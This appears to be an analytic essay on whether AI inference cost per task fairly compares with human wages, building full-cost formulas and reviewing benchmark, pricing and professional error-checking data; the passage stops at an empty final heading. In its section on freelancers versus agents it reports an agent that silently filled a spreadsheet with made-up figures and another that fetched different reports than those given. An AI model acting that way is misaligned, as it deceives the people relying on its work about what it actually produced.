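# Is inference cost per task a sound basis for comparing AI and human cognitive labour?

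## The comparison and the costs it leaves out

Inference cost per task is what a user pays to run a trained AI model on one piece of work. Forecasters, corporate buyers and economists often compare it with what a person would earn for the same work. The model is usually far cheaper, producing for a few dollars, or sometimes a few cents, what a professional produces for hundreds of dollars. In September 2025, OpenAI released a benchmark of office tasks from 44 occupations, described in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI wrote that leading models of that year could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts" (quoted in Constellation Research, *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark*). It added that these figures were based only on running time and billing rates, and excluded human oversight, repeated attempts and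 the work of fitting the output into a real workplace.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given the best-known statements of the trend behind the gap. He wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months", and in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) he expected the cost of intelligence to "converge to near the cost of electricity". But in the February essay he also imagines an AI software engineer and concedes that it "will require lots of human supervision and direction". That supervision adds a labour cost that does not fall tenfold a year.

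People use the comparison in three ways. One is to forecast which work machines will take over. A 2024 MIT study cited by Fortune (2026) estimated what it would take for AI to do vision-based jobs at a human level, and found that automation would be cost-effective in about 23% of those roles.

Another is deciding what a firm should buy. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) reported that some companies were spending more on AI than on salaries, and quoted Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that his team's compute cost far more than its employees. A team's total compute bill can exceed its payroll even if AI is a hundred times cheaper than a person on each task, because a firm can run a cheap task many times, and a team like Catanzaro's may also use much of its compute for things that employees would not otherwise do.

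The last use of the comparison is to predict wages. The argument is that if a machine will do a job for three dollars, nobody will keep paying a person three hundred, so either the person's pay falls or they find other work.

How exact the comparison must be depends on its use. A buyer mostly needs to know which option is cheaper for its own tasks, and by how much. A forecaster needs to know when the cheaper option will change, and therefore how each part of the cost changes over time. For wages, the size of the gap matters a good deal, because the full cost of replacing a worker limits that worker's pay, and inference may be a small part of that cost.

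### What the inference price covers

Inference is the work a trained model does when someone uses it. Providers measure the text that goes in and the text that comes out in tokens, each about the size of a word or part of a word, and charge per million tokens, with a higher rate for output. *The price of AI is not the cost of AI* (Bellio, 2026), an article written for IBM, which sells AI services, gives Google's rates for one of its smaller models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, as $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. If a forty-page contract is 30,000 tokens long and its summary is 2,000, generating the summary once costs three cents at those rates.

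Real tasks usually take more than one model call. Bellio describes a developer who asks an assistant to fix a bug. The assistant scans the code, looks up documentation, writes a patch, runs a test, fails it, fetches more context and tries again, often sending the same material through the model several times. Although the developer sees one task, the provider bills for every call. Inference cost, M from here on, is the sum of those charges.

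The price a user pays differs from the provider's cost. Google has announced that the rates above will double on 1 January 2027, raising the price of the same model's summary from three cents to six. The accounts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give a rough idea of the gap between price and cost. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against $5.6 billion of compute, or about two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on compute. Sacra, an investor research site, reports that this ratio had fallen to 1.72 by the third quarter, which Anthropic attributed mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Sacra also warns that the compute figure includes spending beyond serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate the margin on a single request.

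M also has no separate term for the cost of training, the computation that produces the model, because summarising one more contract adds nothing to that cost. The provider has to recover it from its investors or by charging more than the cost of serving. This hardly matters to a buyer, for whom the invoice price is the right number. It matters more to a forecaster, because a price that investors subsidise can rise, and a price with a large margin can fall without any technical progress.

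### From a draft to a usable result

A company might want a two-page summary of that forty-page contract, a supply agreement, so that a manager can decide whether to renew it. A model drafts the summary in about a minute, but the company incurs several further costs before the manager can decide.

Verification, or review, means checking whether the summary is good enough to use, and its cost is R. Some of it is quick, because a lawyer can trace each statement in the summary back to its clause. But a summary can also leave something out, and to find a missing clause the lawyer has to read the contract, which is a large part of the work of writing the summary.

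Error correction is the work of repairing the draft or starting again if the lawyer rejects it. How often this happens depends on the acceptance rate, w, the share of outputs that the reviewer judges usable as delivered.

Reviewers also miss some mistakes. An undetected error occurs with probability e and causes a loss L. For example, if the summary gives the notice period as 30 days, the contract requires 90, and the lawyer does not catch the mistake, the manager misses the window and the company pays for another year of supplies it did not want. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people checking the record of the agent's steps overlooked small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

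Liability determines who bears L. It may fall on the company, the lawyer who approved the summary, an insurer or the software vendor, so a buyer's own accounts may show all of it or none. Disputes and insurance premiums add to the total.

Oversight labour is the human time spent instructing, monitoring, approving and answering for the model's work. Some of this work can't be assigned to any single contract summary, such as writing the standing instructions, deciding which contracts the model may see, and sampling last month's output. In *Avatar Intelligence*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a score for AI agents that measures oversight labour separately from computing cost. It counts interventions, supervision time, the difficulty of the decisions left to the user and the burden of being accountable. They deliberately gave the score no lower limit because, they argue, an agent can create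 any amount of work for the people around it.

### The full cost by either route

For one attempt by the model, with a person redoing whatever the reviewer rejects, the expected cost is

C = M + R + (1 − w)H + eL + K

where H is the cost of having a qualified person do the task without AI, and K is a share of set-up and standing oversight. Every rejected draft goes to a person who finishes the job, so C is the full cost of one usable result. It is easy to divide by the wrong thing here. In an invented case of Bellio's, 100 bug fixes use $30 of tokens and 60 of them pass. That makes 30 cents per task submitted or 50 cents per accepted fix, and on either count 40 bugs remain open and nobody has paid the reviewers.

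The first three terms are the formula that Patwardhan and colleagues use for a single reviewed try, though their w is the share of model outputs that graders preferred to a human expert's, a stricter standard than "usable". Without eL and K, using the model is cheaper than using a human only if M + R is less than wH. Even if M is tiny, when review costs half as much as the human's work, the model has to succeed more than half the time to save money. The formula somewhat understates the model's savings, since a lawyer who rejects a summary over one bad paragraph will often fix that paragraph rather than redo the whole summary.

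The terms also depend on one another. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who hands a task to an AI system and chooses how hard to check the result. Let p be the chance that the output is right and φ the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one. If reviewers never reject good work, then in the notation above

1 − w = (1 − p)φ and e = (1 − p)(1 − φ)

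More effort raises φ, with diminishing returns, and each further unit of effort costs more than the last. If the reviewer gets careless, R falls and w rises because fewer drafts are sent back, so the system looks cheaper and better while e grows unnoticed. A high acceptance rate can result from a good model or a careless review, and no one can tell which from the rate alone.

Huang and colleagues add that the person who chooses how much effort to make often doesn't bear the loss, so a worker can gain by delegating while the employer is worse off. In their model, this can happen even when the AI costs nothing to run.

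Human work has the same structure:

C_H = H + R_H + (1 − w_H)H + e_H L + K_H

A senior lawyer reads a junior's summaries, sends some back and misses a few bad ones, and the firm has to recruit, train and manage the junior. Comparisons often leave out these costs. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't count the cost of reviewing human work or the chance that the work is poor, and they also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. In Huang and colleagues' no-AI baseline, the worker can fail, but nobody checks the work. Including the cost of a reviewer for the model but not for the person is also a mistake. It makes the model look too expensive, which is the opposite error from comparing M with H.

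### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are made up. A lawyer spends three hours on the summary at $100 an hour, so H is $300. Running the model costs $3, which reproduces the hundredfold gap. Of 100 model summaries, 70 are right, and the reviewer catches 24 of the 30 wrong ones, so w is 0.76 and e is 0.06. Of 100 lawyers' summaries, 93 are right, and a colleague catches 5 of the 7 wrong ones. An undetected error costs $1,000 on average, and redone summaries are always right.

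| Cost per usable summary | Model, then review | Lawyer, then review |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | $3 | $300 |
| Review | $90 | $40 |
| Redoing rejected work | 0.24 × $300 = $72 | 0.05 × $300 = $15 |
| Expected loss from undetected errors | 0.06 × $1,000 = $60 | 0.02 × $1,000 = $20 |
| Share of set-up and standing costs | $15 | $25 |
| Total | $240 | $400 |

The model route is 40% cheaper, not 99%. A further tenfold fall in token prices would cut the $240 by $2.70. Raising the acceptance rate by one percentage point through better drafts would save $3 in rework alone, as much as making the model free.

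The result depends on how much an error costs. Errors slip through 6% of the time on the model route and 2% on the lawyer route, so each extra $1,000 of loss per error narrows the model's lead by $40. The two routes cost the same at $5,000 per error, and above that the lawyer is cheaper, even though M is still a hundredth of H. If the summary is only for a colleague's orientation and an error costs $300, the company does better to skip the review. It then pays $3 for the draft, $15 for overheads and an expected $90 for mistakes, or $108 in total.

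Subtracting one identity from the other gives the saving from using the model:

C_H − C = (H − M) − (R − R_H) − (w_H − w)H − (e − e_H)L − (K − K_H)

Comparing inference cost with a wage counts only the first bracket. In the table, that bracket is $297, and the others reduce it by $137. The comparison is sound where the omitted terms are small or similar on both sides. Review costs are nearly the same for AI and human work at a software firm that runs the same automatic tests on every patch. They differ at a hospital that must have a doctor sign off each machine-written report but lets doctors' own reports go out without a second reader.

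If the omitted costs are similar on both sides, they cancel out of the dollar saving, which is what a buyer wants to know, but they still change the ratio. Adding $100 of review and other costs to both routes leaves the saving at $297 but raises the costs to $103 and $400, so the hundredfold ratio falls to roughly fourfold. The ratio holds only if the omitted costs on the model's side are small next to M, which is just $3.

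## Price data and benchmarks: inference cost per task against wages

Researchers calculate a cost ratio from two estimates. For the model, they count the tokens it used on a set of tasks and multiply by the provider's prices. For the person, they either record what people charged for the same tasks or multiply the hours people needed by an hourly rate. The ratio can change more than tenfold depending on which attempts they count. An average over successful attempts leaves out the money spent on failures, which an average over all attempts includes. Neither average includes the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

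### People and agents on the same tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared freelancers with AI agents, systems in which a model works through a task in many steps by writing programs and operating a computer. The researchers hired 48 people on the freelance marketplace Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks, and gave the same tasks to four agents. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included checking attendance records and building a company's landing page. The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and a program scored both the freelancers' and the agents' work at several checkpoints.

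The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. Wang and colleagues priced two of the agents, both built on the open-source framework OpenHands. The one using GPT-4o, released in 2024, cost $0.94 per task, and the one using Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, cost $2.39. The freelancers cost about 26 and 10 times as much as these agents, a far smaller gap than the 474-fold one that Patwardhan and colleagues calculated for one model in GDPval.

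Both averages include tasks the agents got wrong, so the $22.40 difference between them is not a saving when the agent's $2.39 output is unusable. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of the failures were hard to see. One agent couldn't read the figures in images of bills, so it put plausible made-up ones in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble extracting numbers from the company reports it was given and searched for reports on the web instead.

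Wang and colleagues concede that human oversight "may still be necessary to verify the correctness of agent-produced work", but they do not estimate its cost. Their recordings of freelancers give some indication of how much time it might take. About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI tools. Freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, whereas those who handed over whole tasks took 17.7% longer, partly because they had to check and debug the results. The 17.7% figure is weak evidence of how much time checking adds in general, because it comes from only about three workflows and the freelancers involved tended to be less skilled at the tasks they handed over.

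### Paying for failed attempts

One way to deal with failures is to include them in the price of success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected spending per correct answer as

v = M / p

where M is the inference cost of one attempt and p is the chance that the attempt is correct. If attempts are independent, a model needs 1/p of them on average to get its first success. A $2 attempt that works a quarter of the time therefore costs $8 per correct answer, and a model that never succeeds has an infinite cost.

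Erol and colleagues then look for the cheapest way to get each answer, from either a model or a human expert at market rates. They tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on six sets of questions, including one from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. With experts and the small model Llama-3.1-8B available, a correct AIME answer cost $15.33 on average, because the experts had to do most of the problems. When o3-mini, a reasoning model that costs more per token, replaced Llama, the average fell to $2.03. Most of that probably paid for experts to do the few problems that o3-mini never solved.

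Between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest cost of a correct answer halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500, another set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on the AIME. But four of the six sets included at least one problem that none of the ten models could solve, so the experts were still needed.

Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their main results leave out verification costs, waiting time and tool charges. They also assume that a qualified expert is practically always right, which makes human labour look better. The models may have seen some of these public questions in training, which would make them look better too.

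### The dispute over METR's data

For work longer than contest problems, which take minutes, much of the cost evidence comes from METR, a research organisation. METR records how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, most of them in software, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of each agent's success rate against the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which it succeeds on half the tasks. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, from a few seconds to hours.

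In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the cost of running AI agents was growing along with their horizons, the length of the tasks they can complete. An agent may manage longer tasks because the model is better, or because METR lets it use more tokens. If horizons and costs both triple every year, the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, agents become less competitive with people even as they take on longer work, and anyone forecasting from horizons alone will expect automation too early.

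Ord used a METR chart that plots the time horizon each model reached against the amount it could spend per task. He divided the spending by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. People cost about $120 an hour however long the task. A model's hourly cost falls as the budget grows, reaches a minimum that Ord calls the sweet spot, and then climbs as extra spending extends the horizon by less and less. He places the saturation point where a 10% increase in cost extends the horizon by only 1%.

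At their sweet spots, the models on the chart cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3). Near their limits, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same as a person, for two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He noted, though, that he had only a few models and that the costs for OpenAI's looked too high, perhaps by several times, because METR had estimated them from the price of an older model, o1.

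METR has also published data on individual runs, from which one can calculate the ratio of a model's token cost to what a person would cost for the same task. Among tasks that a model completed and whose length was close to its time horizon (between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long), the median ratio is about 3% for frontier models in early 2026. This ratio hasn't risen as horizons have grown from minutes to hours. Including failed runs raises it for some reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, which used a lot of tokens on tasks they failed, but there is still no upward trend. A spending limit also makes little difference to the pace of progress. Even if a run counts as a success only when it costs less than 1/32 of the human price, the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024.

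The two methods give very different costs for the same model. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours, the median run cost $1.29. By Ord's method, it needs a budget of at least $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range. The difference arises because METR fits the curve to tasks of every length, so a success on an eight-hour task raises the horizon even if the horizon is under two hours. Above a budget of $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon comes from tasks of four to sixteen hours. The budget has to cover those expensive runs, but Ord divides it by the much shorter horizon, which overstates the hourly cost.

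Dividing a model's budget by its horizon gives an hourly cost 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs near the horizon, depending on the model. An error that varies this much between models could easily create or hide a trend. Prices probably explain another part of the gap, since $120 an hour for two-hour tasks implies a $240 budget for GPT-5, with tokens priced at o1's rates.

The run-by-run figure is the better estimate of what a typical task costs, and the case that hourly costs are rising is weak. Ord's number is still useful to someone who must set one spending limit for a batch of tasks of unknown length. The 3% figure is also biased. Among tasks that take people equally long, agents tend to succeed at those that cost less to run, so the ratio for a company's whole workload could be higher.

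### Finding the failures

If an AI attempt costs 3% of the human cost, H, and succeeds 50% of the time, a company can cap the spending on each attempt and retry the failures it identifies. By the cost-of-pass formula, the expected cost per success is 0.03H / 0.5, or 6% of the human cost. This excludes the cost of identifying failures. METR has a way of scoring every task, but a company often has to pay someone to check the results.

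Suppose a reviewer checks every attempt at a cost of R and never makes a mistake. The cost per correct result becomes

(M + R) / p

With M at 3% of H and p at 50%, it grows quickly with R:

| Review cost per attempt, as a share of H | Expected cost per correct result, as a share of H |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 47% | 100% |

If a review costs a quarter as much as doing the work, free inference would reduce the total only from 56% to 50% of the cost of human work. When inference is paid for, the saving disappears once a review costs 47% as much as the work. The break-even point is the same if a human redoes the work after a single failed attempt.

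Reviewers miss some errors, and more get through when the model retries rejected work. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of wrong results, as in the contract example above. Out of 100 first attempts, 50 are right, 40 are wrong and rejected, and 10 are wrong and accepted. If a person redoes the 40 properly, 10% of the final results contain an undetected error. If the model instead retries until the reviewer accepts something, 10 of every 60 accepted results are wrong, or about 17%, because the retries can also produce errors that the reviewer misses.

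Erol and colleagues give an extreme example of what happens when identifying the right answer costs nothing. They had a small model guess at random on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Random guesses are right a quarter of the time, and the guesser's cost per correct answer was $0.00021, against $8.07 for the best of the ten real models with experts as backup. Nobody could use the guesser, because only someone who already knew the answers could pick out its correct guesses. The paper's suggested remedies include charging for each failed attempt and counting a success only when the model is right several times in a row.

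Retrying also helps only if the next attempt has a fair chance of success. A 50% success rate might mean that every task succeeds half the time, or that half the tasks always succeed and the rest never do. In the second case, retries don't help and a person has to do half the work, so the cost is at least 53% of H even if review is free. The problems that none of Erol and colleagues' models could solve suggest that real workloads contain some tasks like this.

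Some benchmark scores also leave out the cost of identifying the best run. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares agents on long AI research and development tasks and ranks them by the best of three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 0.790, at an average of $89.90 per task for a single run, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50 per run. A company that wanted Claude's best of three would pay about $270 per task for all three runs and then have to work out which was best.

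An automatic test can make each check almost free, but someone has to write it first. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent running on a small local device used a few tens of kilojoules of electricity per solved task, worth less than a cent. The largest cost was labour, which no meter recorded. For each new type of task, the researchers had to write and calibrate an independent verification script, isolate the runs so that one could not read another's answers, and keep records complete enough for an audit, all before they got the first comparable result. A firm that runs the same kind of task ten thousand times can spread the cost of that work across all of them, which makes the 6% figure more realistic for it than for a firm whose tasks are all different.

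### Token prices and tokens per task

The price of a token and the number of tokens a task takes often move in opposite directions. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at Fable 5's input and output prices and cut the price of rereading cached text by 75%. The cost per task still rose 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent AI testing company. The new model produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens, and without the price cut a task would have cost $5.16.

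OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, was the reverse case. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's token prices were two and a half times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it needed only a third of the tokens on coding tasks, so the cost per task hardly changed. In both cases, buyers could not have predicted how their bills would change from the price list alone.

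Users can also choose how long a model works on a problem. Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, and the highest uses 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest. The extra tokens raise its score on Artificial Analysis' main index from 58 to 66. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raises the score only from 65 to 66, but increases the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

The cost of a fixed level of ability is falling very fast. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of its cost per task. It was published less than eleven weeks after the company's report on GPT-6 Astra. Altman's figure of a tenfold annual fall refers to this kind of comparison. A buyer who always wants the best model, or who gives the models harder work each year, may see no fall.

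The newest models can cost tens of dollars per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task on the November 2026 index, with the model at its highest setting. The cost is seven times the September figure for Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis had made the tests much harder in between. It announced on 4 September that it was adding office projects that would take people weeks and dropping a set of science questions that models had mastered (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and a new version of the index followed. A higher cost per task doesn't necessarily mean a higher cost ratio, because harder tasks also take people longer.

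Other 2026 tests have similar costs. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) compares coding agents, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers the office projects. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tests agents on physics engineering, and its costs include failed attempts but not simulation or infrastructure.

| Tasks | Model | Score | Inference cost per task | Source |
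|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed index, November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | Artificial Analysis |
| Mixed index, November | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | $6.44 | Artificial Analysis |
| Coding, November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 | Artificial Analysis |
| Coding, November | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 | Artificial Analysis |
| Coding, November | Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 | Artificial Analysis |
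| Office projects, July | Claude Fable 5 | 1574 | $22.30 | Artificial Analysis |
| Office projects, July | Claude Opus 5 | 1720 | $17.79 | Artificial Analysis |
| Physics engineering (reimplementation) | GPT-6 Astra | 0.417 | $32.98 | *PhysDesignBench* |
| Physics engineering (reimplementation) | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.399 | $4.59 | *PhysDesignBench* |

Scores are comparable only within one set of tasks. Within a set, models with similar scores can differ in cost by a factor of two to seven. The gap is wider when a buyer accepts lower quality. In July 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of strategy and operations work but cost more than 100 times as much, at $3.48 per task against $0.03. Any single figure for what AI costs per task therefore depends partly on which model is chosen.

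Turning these costs into ratios also requires knowing how long the same tasks take a human. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, $26.54 buys 13 minutes of an engineer's work. Fable 5.2 would therefore cost 22% as much as the engineer on a one-hour task and a little under 3% as much on an eight-hour task.

The success rate matters just as much, and it is still low on the hardest professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, though safety filters that block some of the biology and cybersecurity tasks lower both scores. Even if every attempt had the same 19.3% chance of success, a correct result would take more than five attempts on average, and somebody would have to recognise the four or so failures.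 Kan and colleagues also remark that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

### Token bills larger than salaries

In 2026 some companies found that the cost of cheap tasks adds up quickly. By April, Uber's chief technology officer had used up the year's AI budget, according to a report cited by Axios. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm, as saying "I probably spend more than my salary on Claude", and mentions users with token bills above $150,000 a month. Uber later limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*).

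Dina (2026), in *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*, gives figures from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. The top 1% of firms spent $7,500 per employee per month on AI ($90,000 a year), while the median firm spent $11.38.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning* points out that Catanzaro's remark about his team's compute could refer to the total cost or the cost of a given amount of work. Enough cheap tasks can add up to any total, but a bill as large as a salary is still surprising given a cost ratio of 3%. If Linder's tokens cost as much as he does, and his agents work at 3% of the human price, they must be doing the work of about 33 engineers.

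More likely, many of the runs fail, repeat one another or produce things that nobody would have hired an engineer to make. Landymore describes engineers who leave several agents running at once without supervision. Some employers encouraged heavy use for its own sake. Amazon ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and Meta made AI use part of performance reviews. Both have since dropped their leaderboards.

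The human cost H is a fair basis for comparison only when a company would otherwise have paid a person to do the work. If a contract summary is worth $5 to a manager, producing it for $3 gains the company at most $2, before the cost of any checking, and the $300 a lawyer would have charged is irrelevant. The summary also takes no work away from a lawyer, so its low cost is no reason to expect lawyers' pay to fall.

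Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against limiting token spending, saying that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind. The article's headline example is a business that scrapped several marketing jobs at $60,000 each and hired one person at a far higher salary. If that person directs the agents and is responsible for their output, the comparison should count the salary as a cost of using AI, along with the tokens.

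## What human work costs beyond the wage

Defenders of comparing inference cost directly with wages reasonably object to adding the cost of reviewers and supervisors only to the AI side. Employers also pay to check, correct, supervise and insure people, and wages don't include those costs, so leaving them out makes AI look more expensive relative to people than it is. The strength of this objection depends on how large those costs are and whether employers also pay them when they use a model.

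### Benefits, hiring and training

Benefits are the easiest of these costs to measure. In June 2026, private employers in the United States paid an average of $46.89 for each hour worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Wages made up $32.82 of that, and benefits such as paid leave and insurance made up the other $14.07, or 30.0%. For full-time workers, benefits were 31.5% of the $54.00 total. Because these percentages are shares of the total, an analyst who starts from a wage has to add 43% to reach the average employer cost, or 46% for a full-time worker.

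An analyst who starts from a freelancer's fee or a law firm's billing rate should add nothing for benefits, since that price already has to cover the seller's holidays and insurance. Benefits also raise the cost of using the AI, because the people who review its work receive them too. If the $100 an hour in the contract example were only the lawyer's wage, adding 46% for benefits to every hour of drafting, review and rework would raise the cost of using the lawyer from $400 to $563 and the cost of using the model from $240 to $315. The model would then be 44% cheaper instead of 40%.

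A company pays for recruitment and training once and spreads the cost over the time a person stays. If hiring and training a lawyer cost $20,000 (an invented figure) and the lawyer worked 1,800 hours a year, that would come to about $11 an hour if the lawyer left after one year and less than $3 if they stayed for four. A model also has start-up costs, such as writing instructions and building tests, which the company spreads over the tasks it runs before it changes models. New models come out every few months, so that period may be short, but a model can complete a great many tasks in that time.

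### The cost of delegating

Supervision costs money even when workers are competent, because their interests differ from their employer's. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) describe an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and lets the agent make some of the decisions. They divide agency costs into three parts. Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching and steering the agent, including budgets, pay schemes and operating rules. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct or to promise compensation, as when a contractor buys liability cover. Residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would suit the principal best.

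Most of the monitoring belongs in R_H and K_H, the review and standing costs of human work. Residual loss is harder to place. If a lawyer works slowly because nobody is watching, the extra hours are already counted in H. If the lawyer skips a clause out of boredom, that adds to e_H. Honest mistakes also add to e_H, though they involve no conflict of interest.

Four years earlier, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had tried to explain why firms have supervisors. They started from team production, in which several people make something together and nobody can work out each person's contribution from the result. When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck, the total weight loaded doesn't show how hard either worked, so each has a reason to slack. Alchian and Demsetz's solution is a monitor who watches the team and keeps whatever money is left after paying the others, which gives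 the monitor a reason to watch carefully.

A lawyer and a model that produce a summary together create a similar problem. If the summary is wrong, a manager may be unable to tell whether the model's draft was unusually bad or the lawyer barely read it. An employer that has a model do the drafting still has to supervise whoever checks the drafts. Jensen and Meckling thought the emphasis on teams was too narrow, because firms have the same monitoring problem with their suppliers. An AI provider is a supplier that charges by the token, so its customers have to judge whether a task needed all the tokens on the bill.

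Neither paper estimates these costs for an ordinary job. Better evidence comes from professions that have measured their mistakes and the time they spend looking for them.

### Mistakes and checking in three professions

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews several decades of spreadsheet research. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. At that rate, a result that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance of including at least one wrong cell, if the errors are independent. Inspectors, mostly from commercial auditing firms, spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets in everyday use and found errors in 94% of them.

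*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) reports milder results. Two researchers independently audited each of 25 spreadsheets from volunteers at five organisations, then discussed every suspected error with the spreadsheet's developer. Of the 381 issues they raised, 117 were errors. Nine spreadsheets had no errors, and 47 of the errors had no effect on any number. Most of the others were small, but the largest came to more than $100 million. Because the errors varied so much in size, the error rate alone is not enough to estimate e_H L. The other 264 issues also added to the cost of checking, because auditors and developers had to spend time on them.

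People are worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Panko reports that inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors in nine experiments with over 1,000 participants. In most such experiments, researchers plant the errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) instead used errors people had made naturally. Inspectors found 54 of the 97 errors, and two auditing programs found almost none.

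Companies rarely inspect spreadsheets in detail. Software companies do far more checking. Testing took 27% to 34% of all development resources across 84 projects at 27 organisations. The cost of checking human work may therefore range from almost nothing, for a company that lives with the mistakes, to about a third of the budget, for one that takes errors seriously.

Software developers also read each other's code before it goes into use. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed the records of 9 million reviewed changes at Google, most of which had a single reviewer. It also tracked the time developers spent in the review tool, which averaged 3.2 hours a week, or 8% of a 40-hour week. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 developers at five companies and found a similar median of about three hours. In one experiment, software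 maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches.

Code review at Google takes thousands of developer-years per year, according to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024). *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that managers often treat review as an unavoidable part of doing business and don't schedule time for it. An analyst who calculates the cost of a patch from its author's hours will also leave out review time.

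Radiology has some of the best data on what a second check achieves. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes the English breast screening programme, where readers must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year and two of them still read every image independently. In the 99,013 mammograms covered by *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers found another 82 but added 530 false alarms. Each extra cancer therefore took roughly 1,200 extra readings, which are worth paying for only because a missed cancer is so serious.

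A second reading can also prevent unnecessary work if someone settles the disagreements, which English screening centres do with a third reader or a group discussion. In the data on 401,682 women in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, the first readers alone would have recalled 20,563 women for further tests, but about 16,000 were recalled after the final decisions.

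Outside screening, the case for a second reader is weaker. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review*, reviewed 46 studies and found disagreement rates between 0.4% and 22%. Many disagreements make no difference to the patient. In one study, a second radiologist strongly disagreed with 17% of the reports on 143 cancer patients, but only 3% had their treatment changed. Geijer and Geijer suggest reserving systematic double reading for high-risk examinations because of the hours it takes.

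The objection from symmetry is also strongest in breast screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading reduced the reading workload by 44.2% and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method. Comparing the software with one radiologist's time would leave half of the routine human reading out of the baseline.

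### Where the symmetry breaks down

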